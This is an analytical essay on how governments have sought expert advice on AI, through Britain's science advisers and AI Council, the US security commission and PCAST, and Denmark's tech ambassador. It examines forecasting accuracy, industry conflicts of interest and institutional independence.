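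The paper met most of the test for anticipation, because it named an ability, gave a rough date and reached ministers. But it presented this scenario alongside four others, including one in which AI disappoints, and stressed that none was a prediction. Scenarios that varied so widely were almost certain to include something that looked right afterwards. A minister choosing whether to spend on cyber defence or retraining needed to know which scenario the experts thought more likely, and the paper gave no probabilities.

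The experts may well have disagreed, or thought any number would look falsely precise. Those are fair worries, and scenarios are still useful for checking whether a plan would work if things went badly. But the office could still have published the range of its experts' estimates. It took a similar approach to the most extreme danger, writing that the evidence was not enough to rule out an existential threat from badly controlled AI, while noting that many experts thought one very unlikely. That was an accurate summary of opinion in 2023, but it left ministers to work out for themselves how much they should spend on guarding against a "very unlikely" threat.

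### Washington in 2016 and Canberra in 2023

American officials had been more definite. In October 2016, a month before Walport's report, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. A committee of the National Science and Technology Council produced it with the office of John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser. Holdren's office held public workshops around the country and received 161 responses to its request for written evidence.

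The committee concluded that general AI, a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. It said this was also the consensus of private-sector experts. It advised that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy.

Only one decade had passed by the end of 2026, so the forecast has not failed. Some forecasters would still back it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert put a demanding version of general AI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The advice that followed from the forecast has held up less well. Governments needed to worry about AI long before it matched people at everything, because a model can be dangerously good at hacking and still be poor at judging a philosophical argument. By asking how far away general AI was, the committee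 drew attention away from the capabilities that might appear before it.

The report also cited a survey that supports a less relaxed view. Half of the AI researchers surveyed put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50% or more. That was 24 years away, which just about fits "at least decades", but even odds within 24 years would justify more preparation than "little impact on current policy" implies. The report called such forecasts highly uncertain, suggested repeating the surveys and mentioned forecasting tournaments as a way to track changes of opinion. Governments have been slow to take up that suggestion, and private institutes have done most of the work.

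They also saw early that government would need better information about AI progress. Their 23 recommendations included having a government group watch for AI milestones and report regularly to senior leaders, and having companies tell government about their progress, including milestones they expected to reach soon. Testing institutes now try to arrange something similar. But a president's science adviser leaves with the president. After Obama's term ended in January 2017, the post stood empty for about two years, and a warning system that depended on it would have had no one in charge. Britain's adviser, by contrast, is a civil servant, and McLean has now served under three prime ministers.

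Australia's experience is also useful as an example of speed. In February 2023 the science minister, Ed Husic, asked for a rapid report on generative AI through the National Science and Technology Council, whose members included the Chief Scientist, Cathy Foley. Australia's learned academies brought together four researchers led by the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, who had spent much of her career at the chipmaker Intel. The report had to cover the opportunities and risks over two, five and ten years, as well as what other countries were doing.

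Bell and her colleagues finished their report on 24 March, ten days after the release of GPT-4. They warned that a few large companies, mostly American, controlled the resources needed to build these models, and that this concentration was itself a risk for Australia. They were more cautious about what the models would later be able to do, and gave no probabilities that anyone could check against outcomes. The report was a good description for one written in weeks, and it shows that a science adviser's network can move quickly when a minister wants it to.

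The report, which took researchers less than two months, became public on 1 June, when the government opened a consultation on AI rules. Ministers proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in September 2024, then dropped the idea in December 2025 in favour of existing laws, a decision that took the government nearly three years.

### Vallance's return and the sovereignty letter

Patrick Vallance, the British system's best-known former adviser, became a science minister in July 2024. He stepped down for personal reasons on 20 July 2026, amid rumours that his department was about to close (Times Higher Education, *Patrick Vallance quits as science minister*, 2026). Four days later Burnham made him chair of a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government.

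The Taskforce's purpose is "the direction and implementation of the government's strategy on AI", according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). It also leads the effort to spread AI through the public sector. It is modelled on the Vaccines Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic. It answers to the cabinet secretary and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, while Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. The same announcement moved AISI into Burnham's office.

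Burnham gets some advantages from this. Vallance has run a scientific advice system and served as a minister. A unit that installs AI in hospitals and job centres will also soon find out where the AI fails, whereas a chief scientific adviser would have to wait for somebody to write up the failures.

But his incentives have changed. As adviser, Vallance lost nothing if he told a minister that a technology wasn't ready. As chair of the Taskforce he has a programme to deliver, and bad news about AI also reflects badly on it. The Cabinet Office stressed his scientific expertise when it announced the job, and people who remember him from the pandemic briefings may still think of him as an independent scientist. Burnham still has an independent scientist in McLean, but there is a danger that he will consult her less because he already has a distinguished scientist in the building.

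Also in July, the Council for Science and Technology wrote to Narayan about AI sovereignty. It defined this as having enough influence over AI's development and use to meet Britain's goals, gain value from it and stay resilient under pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). The council warned that without urgent action Britain could become "a high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology, according to Koopman's *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (2026).

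The council wanted ministers to map the country's AI infrastructure, put one official in charge of coordinating investment decisions, and strengthen skills, research and access to data. It also asked them to try British models in public services, including health and national security, and to set aside national supercomputer time for the trials. One candidate was an open-source model proposed by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science. The council argued that Britain should decide where dependence was acceptable and keep trusted access to the leading foreign systems, not that it should become self-sufficient.

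This fits the earlier work of the Council for Science and Technology, whose *Building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (July 2025) made six recommendations on skills, finance and infrastructure for chip designers. Both pieces of advice go against the AI industry's view that countries without frontier labs should buy from those that have them. They are closer to the views of British technology firms, which would gain if the government bought from them. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but advice can be independent of American companies without being independent of industry.

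Soon afterwards, in September, AISI lost access to new models for 17 days at the White House's request, which gave the letter some support. The loss affected testing rather than everyday use, but it was a clear example of a foreign government restricting a technology that Britain depended on. People outside government couldn't connect the two until the council published its letter on 19 October.

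### Standing without access

Unlike most people who understand AI, a chief scientific adviser gives the prime minister a reason to listen. McLean has nothing to sell, and the government publishes her conflicts of interest. She can ask a university, a company and a spy agency the same question and notice when their answers differ. In AI this may matter more than technical brilliance, since much of the difficulty lies in telling a measurement from a sales pitch or a private fear.

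The British chief scientific adviser's office can read published research and ask companies for briefings, but it has no standing access to unreleased AI systems and no large team to test them. Walport could describe AI well in 2016 partly because researchers were publishing most of the important work. By 2023 the office was consulting experts about systems whose makers had stopped disclosing how they built them, a problem that appointing a better scientist would not have fixed.

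Advice is slow partly out of habit, as the Australians showed, but the delay still matters a great deal. Vallance's review took 118 days from announcement to publication. The length of software task that models could complete doubled in under five months on the faster of METR's two 2025 trends. A minister who commissions a four-month study of what AI can do should expect much of the answer to be out of date on delivery. This kind of study is far better suited to questions that change slowly, such as who is liable for a machine's mistake or which suppliers a country can do without, and the office and the council have done their best work on such questions.

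Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors at the AI Security Institute, signed the letter containing the forecast that Burnham quoted to Parliament in November. They test models for a living, so they seem the right people to judge what AI can do. McLean is better placed than they are to ask scientists with no connection to the institute or the labs whether the forecast is sound, and to insist on a numerical answer.

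## National expert councils: the US security commission and the UK AI Council

A government appoints the members of an expert council in advance, gives them a subject and asks them to agree, whereas a chief scientific adviser has to find the right experts each time a minister asks a question. The most ambitious council on AI so far was the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress created it in 2018, and it closed in October 2021.

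### Who sat on the US commission

Congress asked the commission how to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defence. According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, the law also listed ethics, the risks of military use and the future evolution of AI. Forecasting was therefore part of the job, but the main question was how America could build more AI, faster. The UK Treasury later asked Patrick Vallance a similar question.

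NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* lists the 15 commissioners, whom Congress and the executive branch nominated. Eric Schmidt, the chair, had run Google for ten years and was still a technical adviser to its parent company, Alphabet, when the work began. Robert Work, the vice-chair, was a former deputy secretary of defence. Four others held senior jobs at companies that sold computing to the government: Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was a research leader at Microsoft, and Andrew Moore headed AI at Google Cloud.

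Defense One's *66 Ways to Beat China in AI* (2020) called the commission "composed largely of private-sector tech experts". This was a slight overstatement, because the members also included a NASA scientist, a university president, a former telecoms regulator and Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' research arm. But technology companies supplied the chair and much of the knowledge about current AI. For most of the commission's existence, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were also fighting over a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

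Schmidt's own investments drew the sharpest criticism. In October 2022 CNBC reported that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rule, and his spokesperson said he had complied fully. But the rules allowed him to lead the drafting of national AI policy while investing in the industry it would affect, and the public could not see his financial disclosures.

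### Closed meetings and a lawsuit

The commission gathered evidence mainly by talking to people. Yll Bajraktari's *Letter from the Executive Director* describes meetings with hundreds of people from companies, universities, campaign groups and government, as well as classified briefings and talks with allies from New Delhi to London. Departments lent the commission civilian and military staff. It also asked the public for written comments, and in September 2020 it separately appealed to small and medium-sized AI firms, whose views might otherwise have been lost among those of larger companies.

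Bajraktari reports that nearly everyone the commission consulted agreed that AI was enormously powerful, that America urgently needed to invest more in it, and that democratic principles should guide its use. Their agreement on investment is weaker evidence because many of them stood to receive the money. He adds that the commission would meet anyone working on AI "who was willing to make time", but companies and agencies with something to gain will usually make the most time.

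For the first year the public could see very little of this. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research and campaign group in Washington, first requested records and access to meetings in February 2019. It received neither and sued in September, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*. Its case relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to hand over existing documents on request, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers without being asked.

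The commission argued that the first law did not apply to it. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed in December 2019, rejecting the government's plea not to read the law literally, EPIC (2019) reported. He ruled on 1 June 2020, in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), that one body could be subject to both laws. The two sides settled in July 2021, Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported, four months after the commission's final report came out.

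EPIC (2021) credited the case with forcing the commission to hold public meetings. In its preface, the commission calls transparency one of its two guiding principles and counts five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, more than 700 pages of published drafts and over 2,500 pages released in response to freedom-of-information requests. The figures are respectable, and some of the commission's material was properly secret. But the commission claims credit for performing duties it had gone to court to avoid, and it doesn't mention the lawsuit.

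Public meetings also revealed less than EPIC might have hoped. The commission's notice for its October 2020 session, NSCAI (2020), set aside two and a half hours for commissioners to debate and vote on their latest recommendations. They sent 66 to Congress and the president the following week, so each had a little over two minutes on average. Most of the argument must have happened earlier, among smaller groups. The session did show one disagreement, over malign information such as foreign disinformation. Commissioners put off their recommendations on it for more discussion, according to MeriTalk's *NSCAI Approves 71 Recommendations to Boost U.S. AI Strategy*, which counted the recommendations differently. The final report, five months later, covered the subject.

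### What the commission made of GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, when the commission was about halfway through its work. The commission's final report came out in March 2021, so it could have explained to Congress why the model mattered.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, its chapter describing the technology, NSCAI wrote that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems whose writing was "almost indistinguishable from human prose", citing OpenAI's GPT-3 paper in an endnote. The commission's main example of what might follow was real-time translation for languages with little written material. It thought of the advance as an improvement in language technology.

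The title of the OpenAI paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, referred to the more important discovery, that the model could pick up new tasks from a few examples. Two endnotes before citing that paper, the commission lists the weaknesses of current machine learning, including that systems learn only narrow tasks, fail to generalise to related ones and need large amounts of labelled data. This was a fair description of most AI then in use. GPT-3 was unreliable, but it had learned from unlabelled text and could already do some tasks well and many others badly. A legislator reading the chapter would not have learned that two of the listed weaknesses had begun to lessen.

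The commission had people who could have told it about GPT-3. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and took an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying code in September 2020, while Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, was a commissioner. There is no public record of what he told his colleagues about the model. He may have explained it well, only for his point to be dropped in drafting, or confidentiality may have limited what he could say. Either way, Microsoft's knowledge did not make it into the commission's advice, even though one of the commissioners worked there.

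The chapter calls forecasting the pace of progress "difficult" and says there is "no AI slowdown in sight". The second statement was right, but it gave no dates or probabilities and did not specify which abilities would improve. The commission expected research over the next decade to focus on using existing knowledge, new ways of learning, and more robust and trustworthy systems. The report came out 21 months before ChatGPT, and much of the progress over the next few years came from making language models bigger, which the chapter does not identify as a likely path.

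The commission did better on cyber attacks. It warned in its final report, five years before Mythos, that network defenders would not be able to keep up with AI-enabled attacks unless they used AI themselves. This gave defenders a practical way to prepare. But the warning had no date either, and "AI-enabled attacks" covers everything from a better phishing email to a model that writes working exploits by itself.

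### China and the case for spending

Competition with China was a theme of everything the commission published. Its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) placed AI at the centre of a strategic competition. In 2021 the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade if current trends did not change. Even in 2031 this forecast will be hard to judge, because Congress and two presidents did change those trends, partly on the commission's advice.

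When the final report came out, Schmidt said America needed "more money, more talent, stronger leadership", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. The commission wanted federal spending on non-military AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Some of that money would have gone to cloud companies for computing. The rivalry with China was real, and officials with no stake in any technology company shared the commission's concern. But the argument also reflected the industry's framing, and legislators found it hard to oppose because cutting the budget could look like helping Beijing.

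Not every recommendation favoured the companies. The commission wanted tighter controls on exporting chipmaking machines to China, which would reduce American manufacturers' sales. This is a good sign of independence, though a weaker one because none of the 15 commissioners worked for a maker of those machines.

### From recommendation to law

NSCAI had unusual influence because it wrote bills as well as advice. Its March 2020 recommendations came with a funding table and an appendix of draft legislation, and its final report added draft executive orders. The commission noted in the preface that Congress had already adopted some of its recommendations in the defence act for the 2021 financial year.

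| What the commission wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| Public money for American chip factories | The 2021 act authorised subsidies, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 funded them with most of its roughly $52 billion |
| A national pool of computing and data for AI researchers | The 2021 act set up a task force to plan it; a pilot opened in January 2024 |
| The Pentagon's AI centre to answer to the department's leadership | The 2021 act put it under the deputy secretary of defence |
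| A new National Technology Foundation | Congress instead backed a technology branch inside the existing National Science Foundation in 2022 |
| $32 billion a year for non-military AI research by 2026 | Spending stayed far below this |
| An academy to train digital staff for government | Congress did not create it |

The commission deserves only part of the credit, because others had campaigned for several of these measures and the chip industry lobbied hard for its subsidies, but few advisory bodies on AI have had comparable results. The commission delivered recommendations in stages, through interim reports and quarterly memoranda, so legislators did not have to wait two years to use them. Legislators had less reason to act on the proposed academy, which offered no contract to any large company and would have competed with existing universities.

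The measures that passed mostly concerned funding and organisation, so they remained useful whichever model came next. A computing pool, for example, helps researchers study GPT-4 as well as GPT-3. This may be the best kind of advice for a slow-moving council to give, since it doesn't depend on correctly predicting the next jump in capabilities.

### The UK AI Council

Britain set up its AI Council in 2019 under Tabitha Goldstaub, a technology entrepreneur. Its part-time members came from universities, business and public bodies. They included Mark Walport, the former chief scientific adviser, and Priya Lakhani, who later worked on Vallance's review. Industry was well represented, with Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer of DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), and Chris Bishop, head of Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge. Another member, Marc Warner, ran Faculty, a company that sold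 AI services to the government while he was advising it.

The council published its *AI Roadmap* in January 2021, two months before the American commission reported. Its 16 recommendations covered research funding, skills, diversity, access to data, public trust and the use of AI in sectors such as health. The council's main request was for a national AI strategy, which ministers published that September. The roadmap was a sensible programme for a country that wanted to train more specialists and persuade more businesses to use AI.

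None of the 16 recommendations dealt with general-purpose models as a separate development. The council told the government to look to the horizon and adapt to disruption, which was good advice but too general to test. By then, GPT-3 had been public for seven months, and DeepMind was working on its own large language model, Gopher, which it did not describe publicly until December 2021. DeepMind's Ibrahim could hardly have announced an unreleased project to a committee that included Microsoft. Council members from rival companies each have a reason to keep quiet about the work that would be most useful to a minister.

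The UK government closed the council on 7 July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out. It said in *AI Council* (2023) that members' terms were ending and that a wider group of experts would advise the new science department on AI and other subjects. These experts would complement the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became AISI. Ministers had said in March that they would review the council's role.

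Members served fixed terms of up to three years, which explains why they left but not why the government chose not to replace them. The statement partly explains that choice by noting how rapidly technology in Britain had changed since 2019. By July, ministers wanted to know what the latest models could do and how dangerous they were. A committee of busy people could discuss those questions, but it had no staff to run tests. The government credited the council with a "key role" in both the national strategy and the March 2023 white paper on regulation, and said it had quickly collected information on AI start-ups early in the pandemic. That praise fits the roadmap, since these were achievements in industrial policy.

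Some members said more about risk individually than the council did collectively. Five weeks before the council closed, Warner told the BBC that, in his opinion, governments might eventually have to ban the most powerful kind of AI. His company sold narrower systems that such a ban would not have affected. But a minister may learn more from one member's blunt view, with the interest declared, than from a roadmap that twenty people could all accept.

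### Company leaders at the table

In April 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security appointed a 22-member Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Thirteen members were chief executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and the heads of an airline, an oil producer and an arms manufacturer. Most of the other members were civil rights leaders, researchers and elected officials.

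The board's job was to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. The airline and the oil producer had good reason to be members, because they would have to deal with failures in the systems that Altman's and Amodei's companies sold. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that divided responsibilities between AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and others. The framework was voluntary, and a binding one was unlikely because it needed the agreement of the companies it covered.

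The board lasted nine months. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the department ended the membership of all its advisory committees, most of them before anyone could judge their work. The new administration also made deep cuts to committees elsewhere. The health department alone closed 77 in 2025, although it had closed more than ten in a year only once since 1997, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. A White House spokesperson called the committees redundant and said they had done little to inform policy.

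Presidents since George H. W. Bush have had a President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Trump ordered a new one in January 2025 but named no members for 14 months. In February 2026, members of Congress wrote to its co-chairs about research cuts and the council's lack of openness (Foushee, *Letter to Restore STEM Research Funding, Provide Transparency on PCAST*, 2026). Trump named the first 13 members on 25 March 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos 13 days later, so the council had no chance to warn anyone about it.

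The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) names David Sacks and Michael Kratsios as co-chairs. Sacks is a technology investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, and Kratsios runs the White House science office. The members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Lisa Su of its rival AMD, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. Catz had also served on the security commission.

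Only one member, the physicist John Martinis, works at a university. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, compared the group with the council in Trump's first term, when eight of the 15 people who served were university scientists and only two were chief executives. The other five ran research or technology departments in industry. The difference between research heads and chief executives matters as much as the number of professors, because a head of research can usually explain what a model does and where it fails, while a chief executive sees it more from the point of view of customers and investors. The council can have up to 24 members, so later appointments could restore some balance.

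Its predecessor under Joe Biden also had many industry members. The minutes in PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024) list Su, Horvitz and Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally. But the council had 28 members, including the mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Saul Perlmutter, who did not represent AI companies. The attendance record was publicly available online.

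Some of the current members' stakes overlap. Marc Andreessen's investment firm has shares in OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral, according to R&D World's *A financial stake in AI* (2026). Jacob DeWitte's nuclear company, Oklo, has a deal to supply power to Zuckerberg's Meta. Bob Mumgaard's fusion company stands to gain as data centres use more electricity. The three men's businesses are in different industries, but this does not provide much independence, because all three would benefit if the government decided that America needed a great deal more AI very soon.

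In an interview on Dailymotion, Sacks said the council would advance the president's existing AI framework, along with work on chips, quantum computing and nuclear power. In Pielke's terms, this is open issue advocacy, which is legitimate, but a president who wants to know whether his framework is mistaken will need advice from outside the council.

The council's first serious test in AI is a report that a White House task force on advanced AI, known as the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on 15 October 2026 to commission from it (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The report is to cover risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, in biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and in "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to advise on how government should handle AI.

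Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, was managing partner at Andreessen's firm, so he is helping to commission advice from a former colleague. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Model control is still an awkward subject for the members, because Brin and Zuckerberg have large stakes in companies whose models the report may criticise. They could also contribute more than most outsiders if they were willing to share how those models behave before release.

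### What agreement costs

A council can protect politicians from blame in a way that a single adviser rarely can. When 15 people nominated by both parties and the executive branch agree on a bill, a legislator who supports it has some protection if it turns out badly. Council members also notice problems that colleagues from other fields might miss. Few individuals could have advised Congress on chip factories, immigration, autonomous weapons and the training of civil servants, as the security commission did.

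But consensus statements tend to leave out some of what each member knows. A commissioner who thought GPT-3 was a clever toy and another who saw it as the start of general AI could both have signed a sentence saying that its prose was almost human. Congress would have learned more from being told that the experts disagreed, and by how much.

Councils could keep the benefits of debate without hiding disagreement among members. Before drafting begins, each member would privately estimate the chance that AI will reach specific abilities by specific dates. The council would publish the median and range alongside its recommendations, and update them every few months without waiting for a full meeting. Members who know company secrets could use them in their estimates without revealing them, though their investments might also influence those estimates. Publishing each member's financial interests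 would help readers account for this bias, and separate medians for members with and without a stake in AI would show whether those interests made a difference.

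## Tech ambassadors: Denmark's diplomatic post to the technology industry

In 2017 Denmark posted a diplomat to the technology industry, whereas American and British councils brought company executives into government. A country of under six million people could not expect chief executives to visit whenever its ministers had questions. Foreign minister Anders Samuelsen announced the plan that January, saying that firms like Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries", according to The Local's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017). Facebook announced the same month that it would build a large data centre in Odense.

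Samuelsen argued to an American audience in HuffPost's *TechPlomacy* that Denmark already had a diplomatic dialogue with countries and now needed similar relations with Google, Facebook, Apple and the Chinese company Alibaba. He called this "techplomacy" and said it was "not symbolic".

In May he gave the job to Casper Klynge, a career diplomat and former ambassador to Indonesia. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador describes a very broad original mandate that covered security, cyber policy, development aid, exports, investment, and relations with other countries and the EU. Klynge's team worked from Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing. The foreign ministry's current description, *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, mentions only Silicon Valley and Copenhagen, which leaves the office further from Alibaba and other Chinese developers.

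An ordinary ambassador presents credentials to a state, and both sides have duties under international law. Google has no such duties to Denmark, so Klynge could see only what a company chose to show him. He told Reuters that the aim was to help Denmark understand rapid changes in digital technology and promote its interests and values (*The worlds first national technology ambassador is heading to Silicon Valley*, Business Insider). The new channel would benefit the companies too.

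Diplomatic Courier's *The Rise of the Tech Ambassador* lists attracting West Coast investment and promoting Danish exports among the Danish ambassador's tasks. Every embassy does this, but it is awkward in a post that is also supposed to report frankly on the same companies, because a diplomat who hopes a firm will build a data centre in Denmark has a reason to be tactful about its faults.

### From Palo Alto to Copenhagen

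*Job Opening*, an advert from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador for an adviser in Palo Alto, with a September 2026 deadline, describes how the office sends information back to Denmark. The adviser will build relationships with companies, policymakers and outside experts, follow American and European regulation, and write analysis, reports and diplomatic cables for the foreign ministry and other Danish authorities. The adviser will also help with visits by ministers and senior officials, who can then hear from the companies directly.

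In Copenhagen, the ministry's Techplomacy department reports to the state secretary for foreign policy, as do the departments for security policy and economic security. It is therefore well placed to pass a warning about hacking to the people who handle national security, but someone in California must first recognise it as a warning.

Technical detail can easily get lost on the way to officials. Suppose a lab's researchers find that an unreleased model can break into a corporate network. The lab's policy staff decide whether to mention this to a Danish visitor. The visitor has to work out whether the finding is new and important, then turn it into what the advert calls "politically relevant insights". By the time an official in another ministry reads the cable, the finding has passed through several people who never saw the model do anything.

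Applicants need at least three years' experience in a relevant field, such as technology policy, foreign affairs or research, and must pass Danish security clearance. The advert lists no requirement for a background in machine learning, and the duties do not include testing models. This is reasonable because most of the office's daily work concerns regulation and politics, but it leaves the office with little ability to check a company's technical claims itself.

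Parliament receives some of the office's advice in public, which leaves a more accessible record than most channels of advice on AI. On 8 February 2024 the foreign minister and the tech ambassador briefed parliament's digitalisation committee (Folketinget, *Dagsorden*, 2024). The next day the committee asked for the ambassador's speaking notes, and the minister supplied them within a week (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark, *DIU alm. del*, 2024).

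The committee also had other sources. Its members visited Microsoft themselves in April, and they asked the digital minister for a technical explanation of the EU's AI Act, according to the agenda for their May meeting, also titled Folketinget's *Dagsorden* (2024). The ambassador was useful to them on diplomacy, but they did not need her to meet a technology company.

### Klynge's move to Microsoft

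Klynge left in 2020 to join Microsoft, by then a major investor in OpenAI. According to the OECD's *Casper Klynge*, he became vice president for European government affairs, reported to the company's president, Brad Smith, and led a team that dealt with EU institutions, NATO and national governments. He later moved to the Danish Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses.

Four months into his job at Microsoft, Klynge wrote in *New crew, (almost) same mission* that his role as ambassador had been to improve dialogue and understanding between technology giants and governments. The post's title is fair, because a company's head of government affairs also explains each side to the other. But as ambassador he had done this for Danish citizens, and as a vice president he did it for Microsoft. A photograph with the post shows him and Smith in a video meeting with a European commissioner,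 so by then Klynge was making the company's case to a public official, having recently been one himself.

Klynge's move to Microsoft mattered even if he did nothing improper. The company had hired someone who knew which arguments worked on European ministers and what they worried about in private. His successors also learned that one of the companies they reported on might later hire them, which could make any diplomat a little less critical of them. Matt Clifford's later move from advising Downing Street to Anthropic raised a similar concern. A waiting period reduces the problem, but a small country will have trouble hiring people who understand the industry if it bars them from working in it afterwards.

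### From engagement to digital sovereignty

Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard (then Larsen) succeeded Klynge in 2020. She came from the World Economic Forum, where she had worked on getting companies, governments and campaigners to cooperate on new technology. Her degrees were in international development, business and politics.

Under her, the office asked more of the companies. The 2021 strategy, summarised in Digital Watch's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy Strategy*, aimed to make the industry meet its responsibilities to society and to give citizens and parliaments more say over technology. It also promised a tech council to advise the ministry. In December 2023 an opposition member asked whether the ambassador's work was making the tech giants live up to those responsibilities. The foreign minister replied, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *URU alm. del* (2023), that the ambassador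 led a "critical and constructive" dialogue with them.

Meldgaard also moved from California to Copenhagen, leaving a team behind. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador explained in *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* that the problems now went far beyond the American West Coast, and it wanted to work more closely with other EU members. The move probably reduced her contact with engineers and executives, but brought her closer to the ministers she was advising.

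The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark (2024) set out its current aims in a strategy published that May. It wanted companies to protect children and privacy online, counter disinformation and be more open about "black-box algorithms" and the data behind them. Denmark was still asking how the products worked after seven years of dialogue. The ministry also wanted Europe to become a technological leader in its own right, with lower costs for European firms and more help for Danish exporters. These economic aims suited domestic firms, as did the British council's advice on AI sovereignty.

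By 2026 the advertised job in Palo Alto included "digital sovereignty" and Europe's "technological dependencies." In January 2025 Donald Trump had refused to rule out using force to take Greenland, which belongs to the Danish kingdom, and Danes had begun to ask what would happen if the US government told an American cloud company to cut them off. A diplomat is well suited to report on that risk, because it depends more on law and politics than on what an AI model can do.

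The post has no permanent holder at present. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' organisation chart of 5 August 2026 shows Meldgaard as head of Techplomacy, but its 21 August chart shows Louise Lund Henneberg as acting head. The World Economic Forum's page *Anne Marie Meldgaard* now lists the former ambassador as chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish company that makes chips for quantum computers. Her office had promoted the Danish quantum industry, so this move also deserves some scrutiny, but it has little bearing on the office's advice about AI.

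Henneberg is a career diplomat who previously led the ministry's quantum team, according to V2 Security's *Louise Lund Henneberg*. Ditte Bjerregaard, an earlier acting ambassador, helped set up that team, according to her IDSF *Speaker Profile*. Denmark is strong in quantum research but has no frontier AI lab, so the ministry may have found it easier to build expertise in quantum than in AI.

### What the Danes said about AI

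Danish officials made few public forecasts about AI that anyone could score. *A Conversation with Denmark’s Tech Ambassador* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview with Meldgaard published in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, covered how to regulate AI, how to serve speakers of smaller languages and how to pay for journalism. All three subjects concern how society should respond to the technology. During the talks on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement adopted in 2024, Denmark's delegates said the Silicon Valley office would keep monitoring new technologies, "currently AI above all" (Permanent Mission of Denmark to the UN's *Global Digital Compact deep dive on AI and emerging technologies*), but did not say what the office expected to see.

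The 2024 strategy comes closest to a forecast. The ministry wrote that "in the coming years" advanced AI would alter large parts of the digital world, "automate for both good and bad", change how people work and create new challenges for cybersecurity. All of this has happened, but the passage fails the test for anticipation because it gives no dates or probabilities and doesn't describe any ability precisely enough to check. An official who read it in May 2024 would not have known to expect reasoning models that September, software agents in 2025 or automated attack-writing in 2026. The ministry chose disinformation aimed at individuals on social media as its vivid example of danger from AI, and named future quantum computers as the technology that could break security.

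Denmark's office, a short drive from several frontier labs, gave it no visible advantage over the British Government Office for Science, whose staff in London had been more specific about AI agents seven months earlier.

Two charts in the strategy suggest that the ministry was looking at market value and adoption instead. One ranks the world's 30 largest technology companies by stock market value. It leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private and too small to qualify. Market value is a sensible guide to which companies have political weight, but a poor guide to where the next jump in capabilities will come from. The other chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which measures how fast people adopted it rather than what the model could do.

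Denmark created the post to represent its interests and report on companies and their politics, not to measure models, so it would be unfair to call this a broken promise. The cables are not public, and some may contain sharper warnings than the strategy does. The ministry recognized part of the gap and planned to recruit an AI specialist with "deep technical understanding", much as it was doing for quantum technology. A specialist can help colleagues ask better questions, but a lab would still decide which questions to answer.

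### The EU and French versions

With strong Danish encouragement, the EU decided in July 2022 to open an office in San Francisco, which opened that September. Its first head was Gerard de Graaf, a Commission official who had worked on the EU's main laws for online platforms. He had an advantage over any Danish envoy because the Commission could fine the companies he visited. The AI Act also gives the Commission power to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them. Officials in Brussels hold those powers, so the San Francisco office is still a diplomatic post, but a company has more reason to answer an envoy whose colleagues can demand the information.

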